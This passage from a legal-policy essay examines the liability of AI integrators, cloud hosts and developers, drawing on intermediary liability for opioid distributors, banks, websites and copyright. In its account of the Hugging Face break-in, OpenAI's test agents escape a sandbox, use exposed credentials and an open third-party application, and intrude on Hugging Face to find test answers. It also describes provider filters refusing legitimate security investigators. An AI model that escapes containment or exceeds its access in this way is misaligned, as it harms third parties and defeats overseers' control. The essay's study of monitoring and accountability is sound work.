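In the first version, the agency buys a finished claims-checking agent and sets the cut-off itself. The integrator only connects the agent to the case files. If the agent misreads forms that reach it intact, the fault lies with the agent's maker. But suppose the connection passes on annual income as if it were monthly, so a woman who earns $14,400 a year appears to earn that much each month. The agent then works as designed and still stops her payment. That error is in the integrator's own work, and the integrator can't blame the agency's instructions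 unless the agency told it to read the income field that way.

The contract still matters here. If the integrator promised that the whole system would comply with benefits law, it has made the same mistake as FAST. In Europe it would also have to check what it was connecting. If the agency had bought a general document reader instead, the firm that turned it into a benefits system could become that system's provider.

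In the second version, the integrator fine-tunes a model on the agency's old decisions and chooses the cut-off. The model gives each of 40,000 files a month a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim is to be invalid, and 3,200 of the claims really are. The integrator's tests produce these invented results:

| Stop payment at a score of | Payments stopped | Invalid claims caught | Valid payments stopped |
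|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1,820 | 1,800 | 20 |
| 80 | 3,100 | 2,800 | 300 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 stops another 1,900 payments, but only 400 of those are for invalid claims, so nearly four in five of the extra stops are wrong. If the average payment is $400, the agency appears to save another $760,000 a month, but $600,000 of that is owed to people with valid claims. An integrator with a savings target might choose 60, and this table would then be the main evidence against it. An integrator that never made the table would have to explain why.

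The old decisions can also introduce errors. If caseworkers used to refuse people whose forms arrived as poor scans, a model trained on those decisions will learn to do the same, and its errors will be counted as correct in any test that compares its answers with them. A careful integrator would check a sample of the decisions against tribunal rulings.

The legal position changes with these choices:

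| | Only connects the agent | Fine-tunes the model and sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence | Answers mainly for faults in the connection | Answers for the agent's errors if reasonable testing would have revealed them |
| "The client told us to" | A good defence, unless the contract promised legal compliance | Weak, since the integrator chose the rule |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The agent's maker remains the provider | The integrator is the provider of the system, and the developer remains the provider of the model |
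| Product Liability Directive | Possibly liable as the maker of a component | Liable as the manufacturer |

Even in the second version, most of the 1,000 claimants might collect nothing from the integrator. Negligence law in America and the Directive in Europe both favour the few who were hospitalised over the many who fell behind on rent. Even with the hospitalised claimants, the integrator would dispute whether a missed payment caused the illness. The American claimants could add a civil rights claim like Cahoo's if the agency stopped their payments before offering a hearing. That claim covers lost money and fits them better than it fitted Cahoo, whose benefits had already ended.

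An integrator could also try to move from the second column to the first by turning the cut-off into a setting and letting the agency choose. CoreLogic's victory suggests this might work. It would be a bad result if the agency didn't understand the setting, because the choice would pass from the firm that ran the tests to an agency that had never seen them. Judges could discourage this by asking whether the integrator gave the agency its test results along with the setting. IAPP already advises suppliers to be careful about offering options that would let a customer break the law.

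## What cloud and hosting companies can see and stop

An integrator that has tested a claims-checking agent knows roughly how often it is wrong, but the company hosting the agent usually doesn't. How much the host could find out depends on what it sells. This affects both liability, because an aiding and abetting claim generally requires actual knowledge, and safety, because a company can only turn away customers it can recognise as dangerous.

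### Chips, open models and developers' models

The most basic service is renting out chips in a data centre. The customer installs its own software, which may include an AI model. A company can also host an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and charge customers for each request. Or it can sell access to a developer's own model, as OpenAI does directly and Amazon does through Bedrock.

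| What the provider sees | Rented chips | Hosted open model | Developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Account details, some of which a customer can fake | The same | The same, unless the customer comes through a cloud company or reseller |
| Volume | Number of chips, hours, power use | Number and length of requests | Number and length of requests |
| Network traffic | How much data goes in and out, and often where it goes | Requests to the model, but not what the customer does with the answers | The same |
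| Prompts and answers | Not normally | Yes, as they pass through | Yes, as they pass through |
| What it can stop | A machine or an account | A request, an account or a model | The same, and it can also retrain the model |

A customer can move from the right of this table to the left. Hugging Face did so in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. No provider's filter applied there, and none of the data left the company.

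The filters were doing a gatekeeper's job when they refused an honest customer at a very bad time. A criminal could have made the same switch, and if the criminal had rented the computers, their owner would have seen only that a paying customer was using its chips.

### The proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early account of what cloud companies could do. It proposes that companies supplying large amounts of computing power act as intermediaries between governments and the firms building the most powerful AI, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. It gives these companies four roles and assesses whether each is technically possible.

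| Role | Example | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Keep thieves from copying a model | Yes against ordinary criminals, but not against well-funded experts such as state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much computing | Yes, and companies already kept many such records |
| Verifier | Check that a customer's use matches what it reported | Probably, for the customer's identity and the type and amount of computing. Not for the code, the data or the safety tests |
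| Enforcer | Cut off a customer that breaks the rules | Yes for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

The last two rows have gaps because a provider cannot check which data a customer used, or switch off one dangerous model, without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues rejected that kind of access, and cloud companies' terms normally rule it out unless the customer agrees, the law compels it, or the company needs it to keep its machines running. To disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, one of Heim and colleagues' examples of enforcement, a provider would in practice have to identify the account and close all of it.

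A customer can give a provider a false name or address, but it can hardly falsify the number of chips it rented or the hours it used them, because the provider counts those itself. Several providers told the researchers in interviews that, to improve their services, they already collected more detailed measurements, such as how hard each chip was working and how much data passed between machines.

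The proposal has two limits that matter for liability. It covers only the few customers that use enormous amounts of computing, and it excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. It therefore covers the kind of provider that sees the least. Heim and colleagues thought the same roles might help with the excluded services if governments wanted to regulate them.

Record keeping may be the most useful role in a lawsuit. The researchers wanted providers to keep records partly so that investigators could trace an incident and identify who was responsible. Such records might show that a harmful system ran on a certain customer's machines on a certain day, even if the provider did not know it at the time.

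### Telling one kind of computing from another

Since 2024, research has focused on identifying what customers are doing without reading their data, especially whether they are training a model or running a finished one (inference). Earlier researchers had sorted AI jobs by type with 95% accuracy, using measurements from more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues thought a 5% error rate might still be too high.

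Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a month, and ten of them are training runs that customers should have reported. Software that classifies each kind of job correctly 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs, so roughly 98% of its warnings would be false. Heim and colleagues suggested asking large customers to declare what they were doing, comparing the declarations with the measurements, and investigating doubtful cases.

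A customer with something to hide might disguise its work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that nobody had yet tested this problem systematically, and that workloads are also harder to recognise when a customer splits training among several providers. Within months, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) began to fill that gap, using 93 training jobs, 59 of which the researchers had disguised as something else. The same study describes a rival method that recognised inference with 87–93% accuracy but made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which no commercial provider would accept.

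Whoever controls a chip can also fake measurements taken inside it. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. Using 930 five-second recordings, software could distinguish training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. This is a strong result, but it comes from one chip in a laboratory, and a data centre has many thousands. In the example above, 97% accuracy would still produce about 300 false warnings alongside ten real ones.

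These methods would help a government enforce a rule about training powerful models. They would help most victims much less, because neither training nor running a model is a wrong. The benefits agency's cloud company could learn from its power meters that the agency was running a model, but it probably already knew that from the contract.

### What providers cannot see

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or travelling, but a chip normally has to work on readable data. Confidential computing uses a sealed area of the chip to keep the customer's code and data hidden during processing, even from the company that owns the machine. Nvidia's H100 chip has this feature, and cloud companies were increasingly offering it by 2024.

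The same technology could also let a provider learn more, because a customer could use it to prove one fact without revealing anything else. An integrator might prove to the provider that it had tested the claims-checking agent on old cases, without exposing any claimant's file. The provider could then require testing before launch, which it could not otherwise verify. In 2024, however, Heim and colleagues warned that nobody had fully tried out such methods in commercial use.

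Confidentiality terms can hide almost as much from a hosting company as encryption does. A hospital may forbid the company hosting its model to store prompts or let staff read them. Automatic filters can still check each request as it passes, but nobody at the company can look back and notice that the same suspicious question came in every day for a month.

When customers buy access through a reseller, the provider can't see who they are. Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 requests a day to a model, and the provider's filter flags 200 of them. If the fraudster had their own account, a fifth of its traffic would look suspicious. But if they bought access from a reseller whose customers send a million requests a day in total, those 200 requests would be 0.02% of the reseller's traffic. The provider can block the individual requests, but it knows only the reseller's name, and closing the account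 would cut off all the reseller's other customers. A provider could require resellers to identify their customers. Rules the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's 2023 order would have required this of foreign resellers of American cloud services.

Using someone else's login has a similar effect. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used login details that people had left exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other companies' services, according to OpenAI (2026). They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. Each company would have seen what looked like an existing customer signing in, so checking that customer's identity more thoroughly when the account was opened would have made no difference.

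Victims often cannot tell which provider an attacker is using. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none, so it could not have complained to the right company. This is a serious problem for any rule that makes a provider liable only after someone reports a customer to it.

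Even a provider that reads every prompt may miss the fault. If an integrator's connection labels annual income as monthly, the model correctly answers the prompt it receives, and the provider could not tell from the prompt that the figure was wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI gave these dates in its technical report that August:

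- 8 July: agents taking part in the tests reached the public internet.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
- 19 July: an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity inside its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.

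OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until 12 days after they first got online. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, using AI software that looks for connections between security signals, and had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and California's attorney general puts the number of agents at about 700. That is an average of roughly 24 events per agent, so a system that looked for one unusually busy intruder might have missed them.

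OpenAI had far more information than an ordinary cloud company because it had trained the models, was running them, and had its own records of the tests. It had also received warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down, made some fixes, and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

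A company can have the evidence for weeks without understanding it. A court would be right to hold those alerts against OpenAI, because its staff investigated them and made decisions. A cloud company would be much harder to blame for missing the same pattern among thousands of customers whose work it had promised not to read.

### Modal's part

One of the outside companies was Modal Labs, which rents out computing for AI. A Modal customer had put a cybersecurity testing application online without requiring a login, so anyone on the internet could run code on it. An OpenAI agent found the application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the security gap was in the customer's code and that Modal's platform was not breached. OpenAI's report supports this account.

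The Modal case is a useful test of what a host could have known. Modal's customer was not the attacker, so an identity check would not have helped. Relaying messages takes little computing, so the customer's usage may not have changed much. Network traffic might have been a better signal, because the customer's machine suddenly began exchanging data with Hugging Face and several other services. But odd connections may be fairly normal for a cybersecurity application, and a host that investigated every one would soon be looking closely at its customers' business.

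Modal would have had a better chance of finding the opening before anyone used it, because anyone on the internet, including Modal, could reach the application. A host could regularly scan for applications that let strangers run code and warn the customers who own them. This would be cheap and would not require reading any private data. A warning makes more sense than a shutdown because some customers leave applications open on purpose.

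The law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts more of the burden on customers. It advises companies to check that they have not left applications exposed on other firms' infrastructure, and to ask their cloud suppliers whether the contract requires the supplier to notify them when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform reaches them. That is sensible advice for Modal's customers, but a contract between Modal and another company could not have protected Hugging Face, which was attacked through Modal.

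If Hugging Face sued Modal for negligence, it would have to show that Modal had a duty to look for such openings. American courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. An aiding and abetting claim would be weaker still unless someone had told Modal about the attack while it was happening.

### What the attorneys general have demanded

State officials have concentrated on OpenAI. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in and any earlier ones, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop running such tests until it could show that it could do so safely. They mentioned that the agents had taken over an application at a "third-party infrastructure provider" but demanded nothing from that provider.

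Three weeks later, Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, to investigate whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. It wants an order to end the alleged public nuisance, the surrender of any profits from the unlawful practices, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*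 (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

These claims suit a company that ran the tests and made public promises about safety. California's main argument under its consumer law is that the promises were deceptive. A similar argument would be hard to make against a host merely because its customer had left an application open.

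### What each provider could have stopped

A company that rents out chips could refuse a customer who is on a sanctions list or pays with a stolen card, notice an enormous training run, and warn customers like Modal's about obvious openings. It could not have noticed Character.AI's conversations with Sewell Setzer, or the benefits agent's errors. A court could fairly treat such a company as knowing who its customer was, how much computing the customer used, and whatever anyone had told it, including the errors recorded in the 200 tribunal decisions. It would be unfair to treat the company as knowing what was on machines it had promised not to inspect.

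The host of an open model could do more because the text passes through its systems. A filter could flag a child talking about suicide, or thousands of nearly identical requests for scam messages. It is harder to decide what should count as knowledge here. Storing a conversation does not mean that anyone at the company knew what it said. But if a filter blocks 50 requests for scam messages from one account and the company leaves the account open, it would be strange to let the company argue that it had no information, since it acted on that information 50 times. A court could reasonably count repeated alerts about the same customer as knowledge, or at least as evidence of negligence if the company never arranged for anyone to review them.

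Confidentiality terms complicate this, because a host that agrees not to store prompts will have fewer alerts it could be blamed for ignoring. A court could ask why the host adopted the terms, and a hospital's demand for privacy is a good reason. A host that offers the same terms to anonymous customers after complaints about scams looks more like the banks that preferred not to investigate.

A developer that sells access directly is in the best position to detect and correct failures. It knows how the model performed in its own tests, it can see the same failure across many customers, and it can retrain the model. If AI agents at 30 agencies all misread scanned forms, each host and integrator might see only its own share of the errors, while the developer could see a pattern. A court could fairly treat the developer as knowing its test results, what its staff's investigations found, and any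 pattern its monitoring reported. When the model runs on another company's cloud, what a court could treat each company as knowing depends on which of them receives the prompts and alerts, and the court would have to read their contract to find out.

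## What happened when intermediaries in other industries were made liable

A host may do nothing about a customer it can see is harmful, and the main argument for liability is that the threat of having to pay would make it act. Legislatures, regulators and courts have already put this kind of pressure on drug distributors, banks and websites. Supporters expect this to reduce harm. Critics expect the harm to move to less careful suppliers, or firms to refuse lawful customers out of caution. All three effects can happen at once, and few studies have measured more than one.

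### Closing opioid suppliers

The clearest evidence of reduced harm comes from closures rather than damages. In *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, Donahoe studied 540 American opioid suppliers that federal enforcement shut down, at least temporarily, between 2006 and 2014: 401 prescribers, 125 pharmacies or pharmacists, and 14 distribution centres. Donahoe matched the closures to records of oxycodone and hydrocodone shipments and compared counties in the same state that had more or less enforcement. The comparison is fairer because closures depended largely on where the DEA had investigators, usually in big cities, and a county's earlier rate of opioid deaths did not predict them.

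Donahoe estimates that the closures cut the national opioid supply by 4% and prevented 5,948 deaths from drug poisoning, about 11 per closure. Closing a distribution centre removed about 18 million doses on average, compared with 1.5 million for a prescriber and 0.8 million for a pharmacy.

The study also found that total supply fell by only 38 doses for every 100 that a closed distribution centre would have shipped, because many pharmacies switched to another distributor. Most of the pharmacies that switched looked honest. Among the tenth of pharmacies that most resembled those the DEA had shut down, supply fell by 95 doses out of 100. Donahoe attributes this to differences in how much risk distributors will accept. Closing one distributor would achieve nothing if all were equally lenient, but if only a few will serve the worst pharmacies, closing one of those few leaves its customers without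 another supplier.

The figure of 38 is sensitive to the choice of model and rises to 117 in a version that ignores changes in state policy. Donahoe found no increase in heroin deaths, but the margin of error allows for an increase about half as large as the fall in prescription opioid deaths. Closing a supplier also differs from suing one, because a firm that pays damages stays in business and decides for itself which customers to refuse.

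### Limits on pharmacies since 2022

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen stayed in business. Since July 2022 their settlement has required them to limit each pharmacy's orders of controlled drugs, and they block and report orders above the limit. Nobody appears to have measured whether this reduced addiction or deaths. The effect would be hard to isolate, because opioid prescribing had already fallen by about half from its 2012 peak, and by 2022 most overdose deaths involved illegally made fentanyl, which does not pass through distributors.

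There is more evidence about the patients affected by the limits, though much of it is anecdotal. The limits also cover stimulants and sedatives. Swetlitz (2023), in *Secret limits to stop ‘suspicious’ Xanax and Adderall orders*, reported that Cardinal sent one New York pharmacist 100 pills for attention-deficit disorder in February 2023, down from about 3,700 the month before. A national shortage of these drugs made matters worse. Cardinal stopped sending Benjamin Jolley, a pharmacist in Salt Lake City, any controlled drugs after his pharmacy reached its limit for fentanyl lozenges. He turned away hundreds of patients, some with cancer pain, and complained that Cardinal was just sending them to pharmacies that bought from its competitors. Cardinal acknowledged that the limits had caused some supply problems. The Partnership to End Addiction, summarising a *New York Times* investigation,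 put the number of cancelled orders in the tens of thousands.

The most worrying cases involve buprenorphine, a controlled opioid used to treat opioid addiction. Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, interviewed 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. Some described rationing the drug, and one told of a pharmacy next to a treatment centre that ran out two weeks before its limit reset. The interviews show how a limit can interrupt treatment, but not how often this happens.

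Hendy, Hill and colleagues (2025) surveyed 601 patients for *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* and found that 192 (32%) had gone without buprenorphine in the past year because they could not fill a prescription. Only 15 of the 601 (2.5%) said a pharmacy had told them it could not order the drug because of an order limit or a backorder. The true share affected by order limits may be higher, because the most common problem was a pharmacy with none in stock, and fear of the limits may be one reason pharmacies stock so little. The survey also missed anyone who had dropped out of treatment after failing to get the medicine.

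Neither study compares the years before and after the settlement, and the problem predates it. In December 2013 a trade association surveyed more than 1,000 independent pharmacists, according to HealthDay (2014). About 75% reported three or more delays from stopped shipments in the previous 18 months, and 68% could not get the drugs from another supplier, Pharmacy Times reported. Pharmacists say the settlement made things worse in one respect. According to the National Criminal Justice Association, they could previously get the drugs by explaining a surge in demand to the distributor, but the new limits seemed more rigid and came without warning.

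### Banks and money laundering

For decades, American banks have had a duty to look for wrongdoers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, they must verify customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. The government can punish a bank for weak monitoring. In 2024, for example, TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

Under this duty, American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts, from which staff filed 640,000 reports. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up about 4% of reports, which would mean roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts. The group wants lighter rules, and the 4% figure understates how much the reports are used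 because investigators also search them without telling the bank. But a bank risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal and very little if it reports an honest customer. The economist Előd Takáts calls the result "crying wolf" and argues that as fines rise, banks report more trivial things and the reports become less informative.

Nobody has a good measure of how much money laundering the rules prevent. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money, but that estimate does not measure how many criminals the rules deter.

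There is some evidence that dirty money moves when rules for banks get stricter. The economists Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams studied Colombia, which tightened its anti-money-laundering rules for banks in 2007. Deposits then fell in the areas with the most drug trafficking, which suggests that the rules pushed some criminal money out of the banks. The study could not trace where that money went. It found that the affected banks also cut lending in other areas, which hurt small firms that had nothing to do with drugs.

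The best figures on refused customers come from a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. It surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80% of them, give or take 11 points, had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. A similar share limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attracted extra attention from regulators. The survey could not show how many of those customers were honest. Its figures count closing a drug dealer's account, as the law intended, in the same way as closing the account of an honest grocery shop that handles a lot of cash.

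### Websites after FOSTA

FOSTA, enacted in April 2018, made it easier to hold websites liable for sex trafficking by removing some of the protection they had under section 230. It also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties if the operator recklessly disregards sex trafficking.

GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) examined federal cases and 27 websites in the commercial sex market. It found that many operators had moved their sites abroad and that buyers and sellers had scattered across other platforms. Gathering evidence became harder for investigators as a result. Prosecutors had used the new crime in only one case by March 2021, partly because older laws already worked. One person had sought damages under the same part of the law, and a court dismissed the claim. (Victims' suits against companies such as Salesforce rely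 on an older trafficking law.)

These findings are good evidence that the market moved but poor evidence that FOSTA caused the move. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the biggest site in the market, five days before the law took effect and without relying on it. GAO did not try to measure how much trafficking there was before or after the law. Gretta Goodwin, a GAO official, told Filter, a magazine about drug policy and human rights, that it might be premature to call the law useless after only three years.

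Lawful users lost services too. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its entire dating section in March 2018 because of the bill, before it became law. Brookings cites studies suggesting that FOSTA probably put sex workers in more danger, because those who lost the websites where they advertised and communicated had to work on the street. An older study supports part of that argument. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp compared when Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different cities between 2002 and 2010, and estimated that the section reduced the murder rate for women by 10–17%. That seems implausibly large, since most murdered women are not sex workers.

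### Copyright notices and wrongful removals

Since 1998, American copyright law has protected websites that host users' files, as long as they promptly remove a file when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. Search engines get similar protection for links. Owners rarely used the system at first. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre, one study found that Google received 734 notices in the early 2000s. In six months of 2013, Google Search received requests to remove 108 million links. The studies cited here predate *Cox*, which may have weakened the incentive to comply with notices.

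Urban, Karaganis and Schofield checked about 1,800 of those requests by hand, comparing the link with the work the sender claimed to own, and found 28% questionable. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that Google was acting on 97.5% of requests. If that rate applied to the sample, Google granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable. Their *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2017) found mistakes by both automated systems and human senders. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that the humans were worse on average, but that automation had increased the volume so much that meaningful human review was difficult or impossible.

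A "questionable" request could still have led Google to remove pirated material. For instance, the request might not have identified the work properly, even though the link led to a pirated film. About 4% of requests had a more basic fault, a link that did not match the work at all. A blog post from Nova Southeastern University objects that the researchers used a database of notices sent mostly to Google, so the 28% does not describe takedowns in general, and that Google funded the study. These are fair criticisms of how people quote the number, but Google's near-automatic compliance is still striking.

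The research offers much less evidence on whether takedowns reduce piracy. A removed link can reappear at a new address within hours, so 108 million requests might mean that takedowns are working or that they are failing.

The measurements for the different industries compare as follows:

| | Less harm | Harm moved elsewhere | Lawful users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing opioid suppliers | Measured: about 5,900 fewer deaths | Measured: little movement by the riskiest pharmacies | Measured indirectly: most other pharmacies found new suppliers |
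| Distributors' limits | Not measured | Not measured | Reported by pharmacists and patients, with no comparison to earlier years |
| Banks | Not measured | Partly measured in Colombia | Closed accounts estimated, but not how many belonged to honest customers |
| FOSTA | Not measured | Observed, but the Backpage seizure may explain it | One closure well documented, wider harm mostly asserted |
| Copyright notices | Not measured in these studies | Not measured in these studies | Faulty requests measured, mainly at Google |

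### The economic debate

Refusals are easier to count than prevented harms, so this research can easily make liability look purely harmful. Spier and Van Loo think lawmakers made a similar mistake when they gave online platforms broad immunity for fear that liability would stifle innovation and cut off users. Besides arguing that market pressure is too weak, they point out that automated monitoring has made it practical to look for bad actors. They conclude that decades of economic research do not support such broad immunity.

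Spier and the economist Xinyu Hua have also modeled when platform liability is useful. Making the platform liable is unnecessary if the businesses using it can pay for all the harm they cause, but it may help if they can't. This is often the case with AI, where the party causing harm may be a fraudster who can't be traced or a state agency with legal immunity.

The best reply is that liability encourages over-removal. A platform may have to pay for the harm a customer causes, but it loses only the fees if it drops a harmless one, as in the earlier example of a cloud company and a customer worth $24,000 a year. Cheaper monitoring does not remove this imbalance and may make it worse, because a company that automatically checks millions of customers has no time to listen to the ones it wrongly refuses. Google's response to takedown requests fits this prediction well, as does Craigslist's closure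 of its dating section, which the site could not have kept open safely without inspecting every advertisement.

The evidence for over-removal is also one-sided. Daphne Keller, who compiled a list of the studies for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), notes that many of the researchers have a particular interest in protecting free expression. She wants more data from people harmed by online content, including on how often platforms leave up material the law requires them to remove. Without that data, nobody can say whether the piracy prevented justifies the 97.5%.

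The two sides are closer than they seem, because people who reject a broad shield need not support strict liability for everything a customer does. Much depends on how easily a wrongly refused customer can find another provider. After a distribution centre closed, most ordinary pharmacies found another supplier, so a mistaken refusal did them little harm, but Jolley's patients had to search for their medicine. Similarly, a dating advertisement can run in plenty of other places, while an agency that has built its operations on one company's cloud cannot easily move.

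### Rules that seemed to work better

No study compared the same industry with and without a particular rule, so the lessons about design come from contrasts between very different industries.

It seems to help if a firm can tell what the law requires. A website could not satisfy FOSTA by completing a list of steps, and Craigslist responded by leaving the market. In 2024 the pharmacy chain CVS complained of "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards" for filling opioid prescriptions (Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). CVS had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government accused it of filling prescriptions from known "pill mills". But vague standards do encourage refusals for their own sake. Two lawyers, Fitzgerald and Thimmesch, have advised independent pharmacies to consider tracking how many prescriptions they refuse because, in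 their view, every pharmacy should be refusing some.

The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) is more specific. It lists nine warning signs, such as an unusual share of patients who pay cash or live far away, or five or fewer doctors writing more than half of a pharmacy's prescriptions for the riskiest drugs. Even a list this precise can be wrong, as when it treats heavy ordering of certain high-risk products as a warning sign and includes among them buprenorphine sold without a second ingredient that discourages misuse.

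The agreement also protects firms that follow the rules, even when they decide to keep a customer, whereas a website may lose its protection from copyright claims if it leaves the file up. A distributor that investigates a pharmacy and decides to keep supplying it must record its reasons, and states cannot later treat that good-faith decision alone as proof that it broke the agreement. In principle this removes much of the incentive to drop honest customers. Pharmacists still complain of being cut off, perhaps partly because the states' promise applies only to the settlement and the DEA is free to disagree. AmerisourceBergen told Swetlitz that distributors were walking "a legal and ethical tightrope" and needed more guidance from regulators. The DEA (2026) has since told the association of state pharmacy boards that it still leaves distributors to set the limits.

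Shared data might help too. Pharmacies had escaped notice by splitting their orders among distributors, according to research described in Medical Xpress (2024). Even when a distributor reported a pharmacy to one DEA field division, the other divisions were unlikely to hear about it. The settlement's data clearinghouse is meant to fix this, but McKesson's website still describes what it "will" do, so there are no results to judge. Donahoe's findings suggest that shared data would be most useful for finding the few suppliers that accept customers everyone else has refused.

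Refused customers also need a way to object. Pharmacies can ask for a higher limit, but they must supply documents and approval may take time, according to the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the distributors' trade body. They must also make their case without knowing the current limit, because the settlement keeps it secret. Krista Tongring, a former DEA lawyer, told Swetlitz that the secrecy stops pharmacies from adjusting their orders to stay just below the limit. Britain gives bank customers more protection. Under contracts made since April 2026, a bank generally has to give 90 days' notice and a written explanation before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime.

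Appeals work only if people use them. YouTube automatically matches videos against copyright owners' files, and in the first half of 2021 it made more than 700 million matches. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of the disputes. The low dispute rate might mean that nearly all the matches were right, or that most people didn't bother to dispute them or were afraid of losing their accounts.

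### What an AI rule could copy

The protection for recorded decisions would be fairly easy to transfer to AI. Suppose someone complains to a cloud company that a customer's AI system is injuring people. The company asks the customer for its test results, finds that the complaint is probably mistaken, writes down why and keeps the customer. A law could say that this decision, if honest and properly recorded, does not by itself make the company liable. The company would then have less reason to drop a lawful customer over a 1% chance that the complaint is true. Victims would need a right to see the record in court, because otherwise companies could get the protection just by writing good memos.

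An AI rule could also copy the British approach of requiring notice and reasons. A cloud company would need an exception for emergencies, such as when a customer is attacking a hospital's network and the company cannot wait 90 days to cut it off. The benefits agency would need the notice period to move valid payments to another system, so that claimants would not lose their income because of a dispute between two organisations.

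Whether to keep the filter rules secret is a harder choice. If a provider publishes exactly what its filters block, criminals will write requests that stay just inside the rules, as pharmacies could with their orders. If it keeps the rules secret, honest customers won't know how to avoid a refusal. Hugging Face was in roughly that position when commercial models refused to examine records of the attack on it. A provider could keep the rules secret but tell customers when it has refused a request on security grounds, and offer a quick human review. It would have to staff those reviews at night and on weekends, because a customer under attack can't wait for a limit to reset.

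How much harm would move to other suppliers probably depends on how many there are. In 2014 the United States had 374 opioid distributors and more than 84,000 pharmacies that dispensed opioids, which helps explain why closing one distribution centre cut supply by about as much as closing 22 pharmacies. Only a few companies offer the most capable AI models, so a person refused by all of them has few alternatives for a task that needs such a model. Scam messages do not need one, and a fraudster can download an open-weight model or rent a server abroad, much as the operators of sex-advertising sites moved their servers overseas. Liability for providers is therefore more likely to reduce harms that require the most capable models than harms that widely available models can cause. A rule that covered both would mostly lead providers to refuse customers who need only a widely available model, and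 it would prevent little of the harm done with such models.
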